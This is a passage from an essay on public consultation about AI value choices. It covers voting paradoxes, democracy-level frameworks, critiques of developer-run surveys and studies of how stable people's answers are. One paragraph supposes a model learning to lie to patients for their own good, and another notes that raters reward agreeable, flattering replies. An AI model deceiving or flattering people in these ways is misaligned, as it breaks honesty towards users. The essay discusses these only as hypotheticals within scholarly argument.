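Two-thirds prefer refusing over adding a note, two-thirds prefer adding a note over writing the essay, and two-thirds prefer writing the essay over refusing. Whichever option the developer chooses, a large majority would prefer another. If the sponsor first puts "refuse" against "add a note" and then the winner against "write it", the model writes the essay. If the sponsor starts with "add a note" against "write it", the model refuses. The sponsor can therefore decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes, even though nobody has changed their mind or answered carelessly.

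Since outsiders often can't tell whether a result came from this sort of manipulation, Riker concluded that results do not reliably express a popular will. He still valued elections because officials who might lose office have a reason to restrain themselves. He described what remains of democracy as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". If he is right, public input can be worth having even when it is a poor guide to what people want.

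Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in a 1986 article, *Democracy and Social Choice*, that Riker's scepticism also threatens the liberal view. If votes are too arbitrary to show what people want, they may also be too arbitrary to remove the officials who deserve it. The problem is easy to see in terms of incentives. Let *V* be the value of staying in office, and let *r* be the probability of removal:

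incentive to behave well = *V* × (*r* after bad conduct − *r* after good conduct)

If voters remove 60% of bad officials and 40% of good ones, good conduct improves an official's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. If they remove both at the same rate, good conduct makes no difference, however high that rate is. Elections can therefore reward good conduct even when voters' judgements are noisy, as long as those judgements bear some relation to what officials do. A defender of Riker can accept this, because voters can often recognise a disastrous government even when they have no coherent ranking of policies.

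Another critic, Gerry Mackie, disputed the premise in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He argued that cycles like the one in the table are rare in practice and that Riker's historical examples of them don't hold up. If he is right, we can learn more from votes about what people want than Riker allowed, and the case for consulting people does not have to rest on removal alone.

### What could replace removal in a company

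Participants in a consultation can't vote a developer's executives out. Users can leave, which costs the company money, but they rarely leave over one rule. Someone may dislike how a chatbot handles religion but keep using it because it writes good code. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, add that switching is harder when an AI system is built into a device or service.

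A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, and shareholders can put pressure on the board, but both will usually act on a value choice only if it threatens the company's returns. Ovadya and colleagues also describe most shareholder pressure as slow and blunt. Legislators come closer to Riker's model, since they can take a decision away from a company and voters can remove them. But OpenAI revises its rulebook every few months, much faster than most legislatures pass laws, and people in many countries use its models.

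Courts can sanction decision-makers without removing them. In the Haringey and net neutrality cases, judges could examine the decision-maker's reasons and find them inadequate. A legislature could place a similar duty on AI developers by requiring them to publish significant objections and answer them. Until one does, a developer that consults voluntarily mainly risks embarrassment. That risk matters to a company that wants public trust, but it depends on journalists, researchers or participants noticing an unanswered objection.

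### The Democracy Levels Framework

A developer can also limit its own freedom to ignore the public. Ovadya and colleagues propose the Democracy Levels Framework to describe how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They based it partly on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the vehicle. At each level, the organisation that starts with the power, called the "unilateral authority", hands over another part of its role.

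| Level | Role of the democratic process | Example: rules on persuasion by AI |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The public makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The public process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure fixed in advance |
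| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules if they are feasible and within the agreed remit |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A set event, such as the planned release of a new model, triggers a binding process |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes, with checks on one another |

A decision moves up a level when the organisation gives away another power, not when it consults more people or asks better questions. A survey of a million people is still at L1 if the company picks the topic and interprets the answers, while a panel of 100 could reach L3 if the company had to adopt its rules. The levels apply to one type of decision at a time, so a developer could let the public decide how its model discusses politics while keeping control over releases.

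Most existing consultations are at L1. Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic's 2023 consultation arguably moved from L0 to L1, because the results informed how it developed its models. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit the statements and on what grounds it could reject them. Meta's forums on AI are also at L1. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts, operates at L4 for individual posts because it regularly makes decisions that bind the company. Its broader policy advice is at L1 because it is not binding.

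OpenAI's 2025 survey also fits the definition of L1, since the company chose the prompts, interpreted the rankings and decided what to adopt. Moving to L2 would make the biggest difference to accountability, because the company would then need a reason to reject a proposal rather than a reason to act on it. If OpenAI had announced before the survey that it would veto only proposals that endangered children or enabled mass manipulation, outsiders could have checked its refusals against those grounds. Instead, OpenAI gave its reasons after seeing the answers, and outsiders could not tell whether it would have applied the same standard to a proposal it liked.

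Higher levels are not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company can bind itself to a bad decision if participants are poorly informed, unrepresentative or open to manipulation. They therefore also assess, among other things, whether each process is easy to understand and whether outside watchdogs are strong enough to hold the organisation to its promises. A level alone can mislead. For example, the Oversight Board has more power than any of the AI consultations, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

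Even a binding process would cover only the decisions the developer opened to it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) traces the stages of building an AI system and finds choices that affect the public at each one, from whether to build the system at all to which data it learns from and what its training rewards. A small number of people usually make these choices. For example, a developer might let the public write its rule on political essays but still decide alone whether to train the model to keep users talking for as long as possible.

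## The case that developer-run consultation confers little legitimacy

Critics of developer-run consultation raise objections that better samples and more consistent answers would not resolve. Some object that the developer keeps all the power. Others argue that public participation is the wrong way to justify decisions about AI, or that training can't make a model faithfully reflect a public decision. A separate worry is that a fair process can still produce bad rules. A developer could fully answer one of these objections without making progress on the others.

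### The sponsor's power

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a former American housing official, ranked ways of involving residents in city planning by how much power they gave them. Her ladder has eight rungs in three groups, listed here from the bottom up:

| Rungs | Group | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation | Nothing; officials try to educate or "cure" them |
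| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism | Listen, speak and advise, while officials decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power | Negotiate with officials, or take most or all of the decisions |

Arnstein listed attitude surveys as a typical form of consultation. On the next rung, placation, residents advise but officials judge whether the advice is feasible. OpenAI's 2025 survey falls somewhere between the two, since the company drafted proposals from the answers and then set some aside as unwise or impractical. Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels Framework also places such surveys near the bottom.

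Critics use the term "participation washing" for narrow forms of participation that help an organisation avoid serious regulation. OpenAI knew of the danger, and cited a paper on it when it invited applications for its 2023 grants. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, studied that invitation and the ten teams' reports, and interviewed or emailed six of the teams. They found six assumptions that most of the projects took for granted:

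- Participation must work at a large scale.
- It should concern a single, general-purpose model.
- One form of participation will suit everyone.
- Its purpose is to extract abstract principles.
- People should reach consensus on those principles.
- Participants should be statistically representative.

OpenAI's terms required at least 500 participants, favoured online methods, and described a hypothetical system modelled on Polis, the voting platform Anthropic later used. Most teams then built variations on Polis. One team reported that OpenAI preferred statements about what an AI should or should not do. This format has people propose solutions without first describing what troubles them. An illustrator who objects that a company trained its model on her drawings without paying her would struggle to express that as a rule for a chatbot. Only Ubuntu-AI designed a way for the people affected,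 in its case artists in Africa, to receive credit and payment when a model used their work.

Moats and Ganguly ran a small exercise that showed how easily an organiser's expectations can shape a discussion. They asked teachers in Kolkata to try writing quizzes with ChatGPT, and expected complaints about Western examples. The teachers did not mind the examples, but one worried that students across the country would learn to predict the questions if every school used the same model. The researchers heard this because they had left time for open discussion. A survey with prompts chosen in advance might have measured opinions on cultural bias accurately but missed the teacher's concern.

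The teams' own impressions partly support the charge of tokenism. Many felt that OpenAI was not very interested in their results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. Marci Harris of Pop Vox argued at a civic technology conference that participation that binds nobody is merely "market research". But the teams also praised OpenAI for leaving them alone to work, and Moats and Ganguly do not doubt their good intentions. OpenAI's 2025 survey dropped the assumptions about abstract principles and consensus, although the company kept control of the process.

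### Facebook's vote in 2012

Facebook once let its users cast votes that would bind the company if more than 30% of them took part. In December 2012 it held a week-long vote on changes to its terms and data policy. DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012) reported that one of the changes would end users' right to vote on future changes. *Our Site Governance Vote*, by Facebook's vice president for communications (Schrage, 2012), reported that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters, or 88%, wanted to keep the existing policies. Turnout was below the 30% threshold, so the result was only advisory, and Facebook adopted the changes.

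Schrage described turnout as less than 1% of Facebook's more than a billion users; the actual figure was just under 0.07%. For the vote to be binding, about 300 million people would have had to take part, almost 450 times as many as did. Facebook could have gone ahead even if 290 million people had voted and all had objected.

A turnout threshold is defensible, since people who vote on a data policy are unlikely to be typical and perhaps should not bind a billion others. But Facebook had not applied it consistently. In 2009 about 75% of voters chose new policy documents over the old ones, on a turnout of 0.32%, or about 640,000 of roughly 200 million users. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) records that the company then announced it would ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid. Only slightly more people voted in 2012,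 but they opposed the company's proposals and their votes did not count. A random sample of a few thousand users would have given Facebook a better picture of opinion than either vote.

Written comments had more effect than the vote. Schrage credits users' comments, together with discussions with regulators, for clearer language on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies. This fits the accountability justification, although Schrage does not separate the users' influence from that of the regulators.

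### Whether participation is the right remedy

An independent organiser would not satisfy Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, who opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, whoever runs the process. He makes five objections:

- The call for participation rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a demand for legitimacy.
- Participation duplicates existing forms of governance.
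- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted, because the public overlooks things and creates new moral problems.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it.

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive side of collective decision-making more democratic. This is appealing for hiring software, because discrimination law already covers it in many countries and a well-run regulator can investigate a biased tool more thoroughly than 1,000 survey participants can. Participation also takes time, and a nurse on night shifts may have less of it than a retired engineer.

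The strength of the duplication objection depends on how strong the existing institutions are. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) describes an American system in which company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 while Congress stayed gridlocked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up and funding their own standards body. They modelled it on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves but, unlike that body, it has no federal agency supervising it. There may also be little law to duplicate on many value choices, such as whether a chatbot should write satire about a prophet. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks but consider eight common sceptical arguments to be misconceptions.

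### Reasons to accept a decision one thinks wrong

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, ask why someone should accept an AI system's decision on a moral question when they reasonably disagree with it. They recognise two kinds of reason, either of which would be enough. The person may have grounds to think the system knows better, as a patient does with a surgeon, or the decision may come from a legitimate procedure, as an election result does. They argue that three current methods provide neither: crowdsourced moral judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles.

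They explain the problem of knowledge with face recognition. A program trained on labelled photographs can recognise a blurred picture of Barack Obama that people would find hard to identify, but it may fail on a clear picture of Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, if the people who labelled the photographs did not know his face. Researchers can discover this because they can check independently who is in each picture. They have no such check for contested moral questions. If most raters undervalue old people's lives, a model will learn to do the same, even if the raters' answers are perfectly reliable, and nobody can show by testing the model that the raters were wrong.

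The procedural problem is that participants don't know what they are deciding. Schuster and Kilov compare two ways to settle whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on a transplant waiting list. In a referendum, people debate a rule, vote on it and can see how the votes produced the result. With crowdsourcing, people judge many imaginary patients, and a program learns a rule from their answers. They can't know the rule in advance, may not understand it afterwards, and can't trace their influence on it.

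Anthropic's 2023 consultation avoided part of this difficulty because participants voted on written principles, but Schuster and Kilov think it still falls short. They imagine a model that advises judges on sentencing, trained on principles about helping marginalised communities, correcting historical injustices and putting the common good first. Even if the public had adopted all three after a proper debate, the model might recommend long prison terms for minor drug offences. People who voted for the principles could fairly object that they couldn't have foreseen this.

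Steingrüber and Baum reply that Schuster and Kilov have mistaken training techniques for ways of choosing values. Experts or the public can supply the ratings or principles for any of the three techniques, so a fault in a technique doesn't show that the public can't choose a model's values democratically. They add that this misunderstanding is common in writing on alignment.

The reply correctly describes what the techniques are for, but it doesn't rebut the sentencing example. Schuster and Kilov already allow that people could choose the principles democratically. They object to what happens during training, and principles chosen by a parliament would go through the same training. Ordinary laws have a milder version of this problem, because voters who support a law can't foresee every judgment courts will base on it. Courts compensate by giving reasons and allowing appeals.

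Schuster and Kilov compare AI systems to public health officials, who make controversial decisions without standing for election. People have reason to accept those decisions because elected bodies oversee the officials, who must also justify what they do. They propose that AI systems would likewise need indirect democratic oversight and the ability to give reasons that people could challenge. Those reasons would have to be the ones that produced the decision, not a plausible defence that the model composed afterwards. On this view, a developer can't fully justify an AI system's decisions by publishing a rulebook, however carefully it consulted people about the text.

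### Principles that no majority sets

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, doubt that a better process would be enough, because what people want may itself be the problem. They cite estimates that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly. In a survey in Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said accepting a bribe at work was "never justifiable". A perfectly representative consultation would accurately reflect these views. Kazeev and Phan support public frameworks for AI, but they distinguish the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination.

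They propose a floor of principles that no public preference could override. A model should be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem, within three constraints:

choose the reply *r* that maximises competence(*r*), provided that *r* is accurate, honest and lawful

Refusing a request normally satisfies all three constraints, so the model can refuse when no useful reply would satisfy them. Making honesty a constraint rules out lies even when they would help people. For example, more patients might finish their treatment if a model exaggerated a drug's benefits, so a model that merely weighed honesty against health might learn to lie to patients for their own good.

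The argument also applies to how sponsors ask their questions. Kazeev and Phan point out that people say they value honesty in an AI but tend to reward agreement when they rate its replies. OpenAI's ranking task may therefore have favoured replies that participants found flattering. Voting on principles, as in Anthropic's consultation, is closer to asking people what they aspire to. A sponsor could use both methods and look for cases where the results conflict.

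Critics can object that the floor is a product of one culture, roughly the modern West. Kazeev and Phan answer that each part of it has a benchmark outside public opinion. They judge accuracy against reality, competence by outcomes, and honesty by whether a model's statements match its own estimates of what is true. They use "lawfulness" to mean predictable rules that apply to everyone, not obedience to every statute. They concede that preferring such benchmarks is a choice rooted in a tradition.

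A more serious problem is that the floor may not exclude the norms they most want to exclude. By their own figures, physical punishment at home remains lawful in over 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. They can cite evidence that beating harms children, but a model could describe a country's laws on homosexuality accurately and report its own estimates honestly while still helping a landlord write a lawful advertisement that turns gay couples away. To rule this out, the floor would need a principle of equal treatment, which has no external benchmark of the kind they describe. Somebody would have to choose that principle, and people who reject it could question that person's right to choose it.

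A floor would still leave plenty for the public to decide. Kazeev and Phan think most everyday disagreements, such as how to balance individual and family interests or how blunt to be, lie above it. Steingrüber and Baum describe ways to divide the work between experts and the public. Experts could handle some kinds of case and the public others, or the public could identify the considerations that matter while experts add missing ones and veto some. But if the developer appoints the experts, it regains much of the control that critics want it to give up.

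### Developers deciding alone

The political theorist Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), defends consultation by arguing that the current alternative is a few AI companies and a couple of governments "deciding on behalf of everyone else". She accepts that an unrepresentative consultation has limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected that exclusion rather than discarding the constitutions.

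Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its 2023 grants, points out that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week in 2025. It then published a new constitution in January 2026 without consulting its users on the text, although it could evidently reach large numbers of them.

Her comparison is a good answer to anyone who would leave value choices entirely to developers. It is less effective against Schuster and Kilov, who want democratic oversight, or Moats and Ganguly, who want participation that starts outside the technology industry. An advisory survey is better than no consultation unless it displaces something stronger. Moats and Ganguly suggest that these exercises might serve as a "smoke screen" against outside regulation, but they give no example of a consultation that stopped a law. A developer could greatly reduce this suspicion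 by supporting laws that would bind it.

### Taking control away from the sponsor

Landemore would begin with the AI companies, because only they can reach hundreds of millions of people quickly. The companies would use their models to interview people around the world and draft a global constitution for AI within months. People would then debate the draft online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. The text would have no legal force, but Landemore expects it to gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

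The first stage leaves a lot of control with the sponsors because their own models would summarise what people said. Landemore herself cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 AI models, some of which appeared more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. The later stages, if there is time to hold them, are meant to let people correct such distortions.

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* called for a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. Their proposal concerns the pace of AI development, not how models should behave. They compare AI companies to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Each would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but will chase the hare if it expects the others to leave. Companies and governments might likewise slow down together if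 each could see the others doing so. That requires a witness they all trust, and evaluators engaged by a company to apply its own risk thresholds can't serve as that witness for its rivals.

Only some of this reasoning applies to value choices. A user who distrusts OpenAI has little reason to trust a survey that OpenAI designed and paid for, so an independent organiser would help. But companies don't need to coordinate on how their chatbots discuss religion, and different countries could reasonably want different defaults. The case for a single global assembly is therefore weaker for value choices than for the pace of development.

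Other proposals would give the public a direct role in governing AI companies. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested replacing the appointed members of OpenAI's board with a global citizens' assembly, or adding an assembly alongside them. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes giving the public power over AI's rules, goals, profits and ownership, partly through a Global AI Assembly. Both proposals would address Arnstein's complaint much more directly than a better survey would. Both would also require owners to give up control of very valuable companies, or legislators to take it from them.

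A more modest role for a citizens' assembly might be easier to obtain. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. An assembly could similarly set the grounds for vetoes in a developer's consultations and check each veto against them.

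A consultation run independently of the developer may still depend on others. Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, argues from fieldwork that citizens' assemblies and similar bodies often produce agreed recommendations that others can present as the people's voice. Schritt links this to what other scholars call "citizenwashing", in which such bodies lend legitimacy to choices that elites have made. An assembly on AI would need money, expert briefings and somebody to set its agenda. A government or foundation that supplied them would gain some of the influence the developer had lost.

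## How stable and how framing-sensitive answers about AI values are

Even an independent organiser would have to rely on people's answers. The most detailed measurements of answer stability come from tasks that only resemble consultations, such as choosing between patients, scoring a chatbot's replies and judging how harmful a request is. In these tasks, people often changed their answers to hard questions, though much less often than if they had been guessing.

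### Moral choices repeated over two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a single kidney, a task Keswani and colleagues later adopted. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the larger of the two experiments, each of the six appeared twice per session.

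The researchers defined stability as the share of times a participant made their more frequent choice. In the larger experiment, average stability was at least 99% on three easy pairs of patients, where nearly everyone favoured the same one, and between 86% and 88% on three contested pairs. In one contested pair, about 63% of answers favoured a patient who would gain 25 years of life over one who would gain 20 but had waited longer and could work more hours afterwards.

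Stability can't fall below 50% on this measure. Someone who tossed a coin all 20 times a pair appeared would score about 59% on average, because one patient would usually come out slightly ahead. A score of 86% is therefore well above the score from guessing, but a person who chooses one patient 86% of the time will still give two different answers in 24% of cases when asked twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

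Carelessness does not seem to explain the switching. On one contested pair, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They switched most when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal priority. Someone who thinks two patients have equally good claims still has to pick one, so switching may accurately reflect that view.

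The researchers also trained a program on each session's choices and had it predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two sessions with the same person agreed about 80% of the time. For an artificial respondent that applied fixed rules without error, they agreed only 89% of the time, so about half of the apparent change came from the program's limits.

Boerstler and colleagues analysed only 19 people in one experiment and 52 in the other, after excluding those who had answered fewer than half of the questions. Keswani and colleagues therefore ran a similar study with 1,410 participants, 404 of whom gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these 404 departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when a pair involved many trade-offs. People who drop out may be less careful than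 those who stay, so a sponsor that counts everybody's answers might see more instability.

Some participants based their choices on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on, which could reflect fatigue or clearer priorities. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each characteristic. When the researchers trained AI models on individual participants' choices, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as more time passed after the training session. A developer that infers a rule from a single survey could have the same problem.

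Neither study tested a consultation. Participants knew they were imagining a life-and-death choice, which may have made them think harder than they would about a chatbot's tone.

### Scores for a chatbot's replies

Ghafouri and colleagues studied material closer to AI value choices. They searched two datasets for cases where someone had rated nearly identical material more than once. In one of them, PRISM, people talk to chatbots and score the replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of ratings for closely matching material, and in 136 of these pairs (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100.

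The 20% figure probably overstates how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 pairs were identical replies to identical prompts. In the other pairs, the rater may have had a reason to score one reply higher. In 44 of those 65 pairs, both replies also came from the same model. The researchers had selected these 44 for being inconsistent, so the pairs don't measure how often people score identical replies inconsistently.

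The researchers then classified the 44 cases by probable cause: 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts, such as a rater not having read the reply, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts are weak evidence that most inconsistent answers about values are empty, because only four of the cases involved contested values, while 26 involved small talk or questions of fact. Of those four, three were classified as constructed preferences and one as genuine. In one of them, a rater scored the same neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 points and once at 54.

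The classification was also partly circular. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about such content, so greetings were almost certain to be classified that way. PRISM therefore shows that people sometimes score trivial material erratically, but four cases are far too few to show whether they do the same with value choices.

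### The same request in different words

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI model are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests that the same people had rated, giving 673 comparisons from 100 raters. The rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 comparisons (36%).

However, the researchers considered one request worse than the other in four of the seven pairs. For example, one request was for a story about children tormenting a stray cat, and the other was for the same story with the injuries described. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences came from people who scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. The 36% therefore includes many sensible distinctions.

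The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged the two requests in each to be equivalent. In 16.7% of these 281 comparisons, the scores differed by more than 30 points. The results varied a lot between the pairs:

| Subject of the requests | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
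| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Only the reactor pair shows a clear framing effect. Raters gave a lower average score to a request about "manipulating boron levels" than to one about how to "override boron control systems", and one rater went from 100 to 0. On the app requests, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points, but the changes almost cancelled out, so the average moved by only about one point. A sponsor that looked only at averages would have missed these changes.

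Deciding whether two requests are equivalent also takes judgement, and one researcher made that judgement here. In the pair about an app, one request includes "detailed steps" and the other "without exploiting them", so a careful rater could have a reason to score them differently. A follow-up survey by Ghafouri and colleagues had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests, and only one pair showed a statistically significant effect. These findings suggest that wording can change people's judgements of AI behaviour, but they don't show how often it does.

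A larger experiment found that describing AI in humanlike language made little difference to people's answers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages to read about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers saw humanlike descriptions, which said, for example, that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The others read about "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, such as who is to blame when it causes harm and whether people might lose control of it.

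The researchers compared the effects of the two styles on 13 measures among the 718 people in these groups. They used Bayes factors, which express how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The evidence favoured no difference between the styles on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they rated AI's effect on society less favourably, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, although this result is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after. Their views on whether users or developers are responsible for harm hardly changed.

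Hou and colleagues did not run a consultation, and they varied the reading material rather than the questions, so their results don't rule out wording effects like the difference between "forbid" and "allow". But the results suggest that a sponsor should worry more about which facts and arguments it gives participants than about whether it describes a model as "thinking". If those facts and arguments change participants' answers, the participants have learned something relevant, so the change is not a framing effect.

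### Missing options and different formats

A sponsor can also affect the results by leaving out an answer that people want to give. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Their choices seemed to show, for instance, that they wanted cars to favour the young over the old. In 2020, Bigman and Gray reported that most people chose to treat both sides equally on characteristics such as age and gender when given that option. A carmaker relying on the original answers could have programmed its cars to discriminate in a way that most of the public rejected.

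The kidney studies also didn't let participants choose to draw lots between two patients. A participant who would have preferred to do so had to pick one patient, and might well have picked the other the next day. The researchers would have recorded this as instability even if the participant's view had never changed.

Sponsors also have to choose whether to ask for rules, as Anthropic did, or about cases, as OpenAI did. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these formats using choices between lotteries. In the study, 267 people made 13 choices and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only a person's past choices correctly predicted 74% of that person's later ones, compared with 71% for an agent given only the instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. When participants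 had to decide which agent should act for them, they picked the more accurate one about half the time, no better than chance.

The difficulty seems to be putting preferences into words. Ellis and Huang had an AI model do the same task and then write the instructions, and agents given those instructions did about as well as agents that saw past choices. Still, a gap of three percentage points is small, and it concerns financial decisions people make for themselves, not rules for everyone.

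### Whether inconsistent raters lean one way

Inconsistent answers do more damage to a total if they lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such a lean in PluriHarms. For this test they did not use repeated ratings. They grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater *a* on each theme *t*:

inconsistency(*a*, *t*) = variance of *a*'s scores within *t* ÷ expected variance of the same number of *a*'s scores drawn at random

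A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across all requests. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average than those of other raters. A rater's inconsistency had a strong negative correlation with their average harm score (−0.65).

Raters who make reasonable distinctions can look inconsistent on this measure. A rater who gives 95 to every request about self-harm has a ratio of 0 on that theme. One who gives 20 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods has a higher ratio and a lower average. The more permissive raters may therefore have been less reliable, or they may just have separated mild requests from serious ones.

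Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. In their simulation with panels of five raters, verdicts flipped on 17 requests when raters were drawn only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Panels this small are common in AI training, but consultations usually include many more people, so each person affects the result less. The simulation shows that the choice of raters can change a verdict, but not that the more consistent raters' verdicts are closer to what the public thinks.

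Sponsors can't easily avoid the problem by recruiting different people, because age, education, politics, religion and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms.

### Recruitment and day-to-day change

The teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 ran consultations. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of them found public opinion changing frequently, "even day-to-day". It gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether the changes were large or whether the same people had changed their minds.

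Chance could explain some of the change. Suppose a team asks 500 randomly chosen people on Monday and a different 500 on Tuesday, and opinion is evenly split on both days. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 3.2 percentage points, so shifts of up to six points would be unremarkable even if nobody had changed their mind. The shifts would be larger if the team recruited different kinds of people each day.

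Some teams also found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more favourable towards AI models' behaviour in general. Again OpenAI gives no figures, but the size of such an error depends on only two things:

error in the result = share of the population that is missing × (support among people reached − support among people missing)

If online recruitment misses 20% of a country's adults, and their support for letting a chatbot give medical advice is 15 points lower than that of the adults it reaches, the survey overstates support by three points. That could make a minority look like a narrow majority. Some majorities are large enough to remain majorities after a much larger error. The Collective Dialogues team produced guidelines for chatbots, including on vaccine information, with more than 72% support among each of Democrats, Republicans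 and independents. Even if the team had missed a fifth of Americans and all of them were opposed, about 58% of Americans would still be in favour.

Most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor access to technology, and inviting them was not always enough. The news organisation Rappler held discussions in the Philippines, where speech recognition software transcribed Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon poorly. If a sponsor relies on such software, it may receive garbled versions of these speakers' views even when their answers are stable.

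### Evidence that people do have preferences

If participants answered mostly at random, nobody could use one set of answers to predict another. OpenAI's researchers tested this with CoVal, the dataset of criteria that people in the 2025 survey had written and rated. Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 who had taken part in the survey and 297 who had not, to rank new replies to 140 of the original prompts.

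For each prompt, participants ranked the reply that people had liked most in the original survey and two rewrites of it by an AI model. One rewrite was meant to meet more of the participants' criteria, and the other to be clearer and more helpful without regard to those criteria. The researchers scored each reply against the criteria and checked whether people preferred the replies with higher scores.

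When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. This was true of both returning and new participants, so the criteria reflected more than the individual preferences of the people who wrote them. The researchers also combined everyone's rankings of the replies to each prompt into a single order. The scores matched this order on about three-quarters of pairs.

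The scores predicted the crowd's order better than they predicted individuals' choices, partly because people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer a balanced reply about universal basic income and 40% prefer one that takes a side. A score that favours the balanced reply will match the majority but mispredict 40% of people, even if nobody ever changes their mind. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how stable each person's answers are.

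The match was lower in the original survey, at about 60% of pairs, even though the same participants had written the criteria after seeing those replies. Hitzig and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because the sets of replies differed. The later study also included a rewrite designed to meet the criteria as one of its three replies, so the test partly measured whether people liked such rewrites. The results still show that participants' stated reasons had some connection with what they and others later preferred.

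OpenAI's data don't show how often a participant would repeat an answer. The 685 returning participants saw prompts they had judged before, but two of the three replies were new, so nobody compared the same two replies again. OpenAI could have measured this by including two of the original replies.

### Whether deliberation steadies answers

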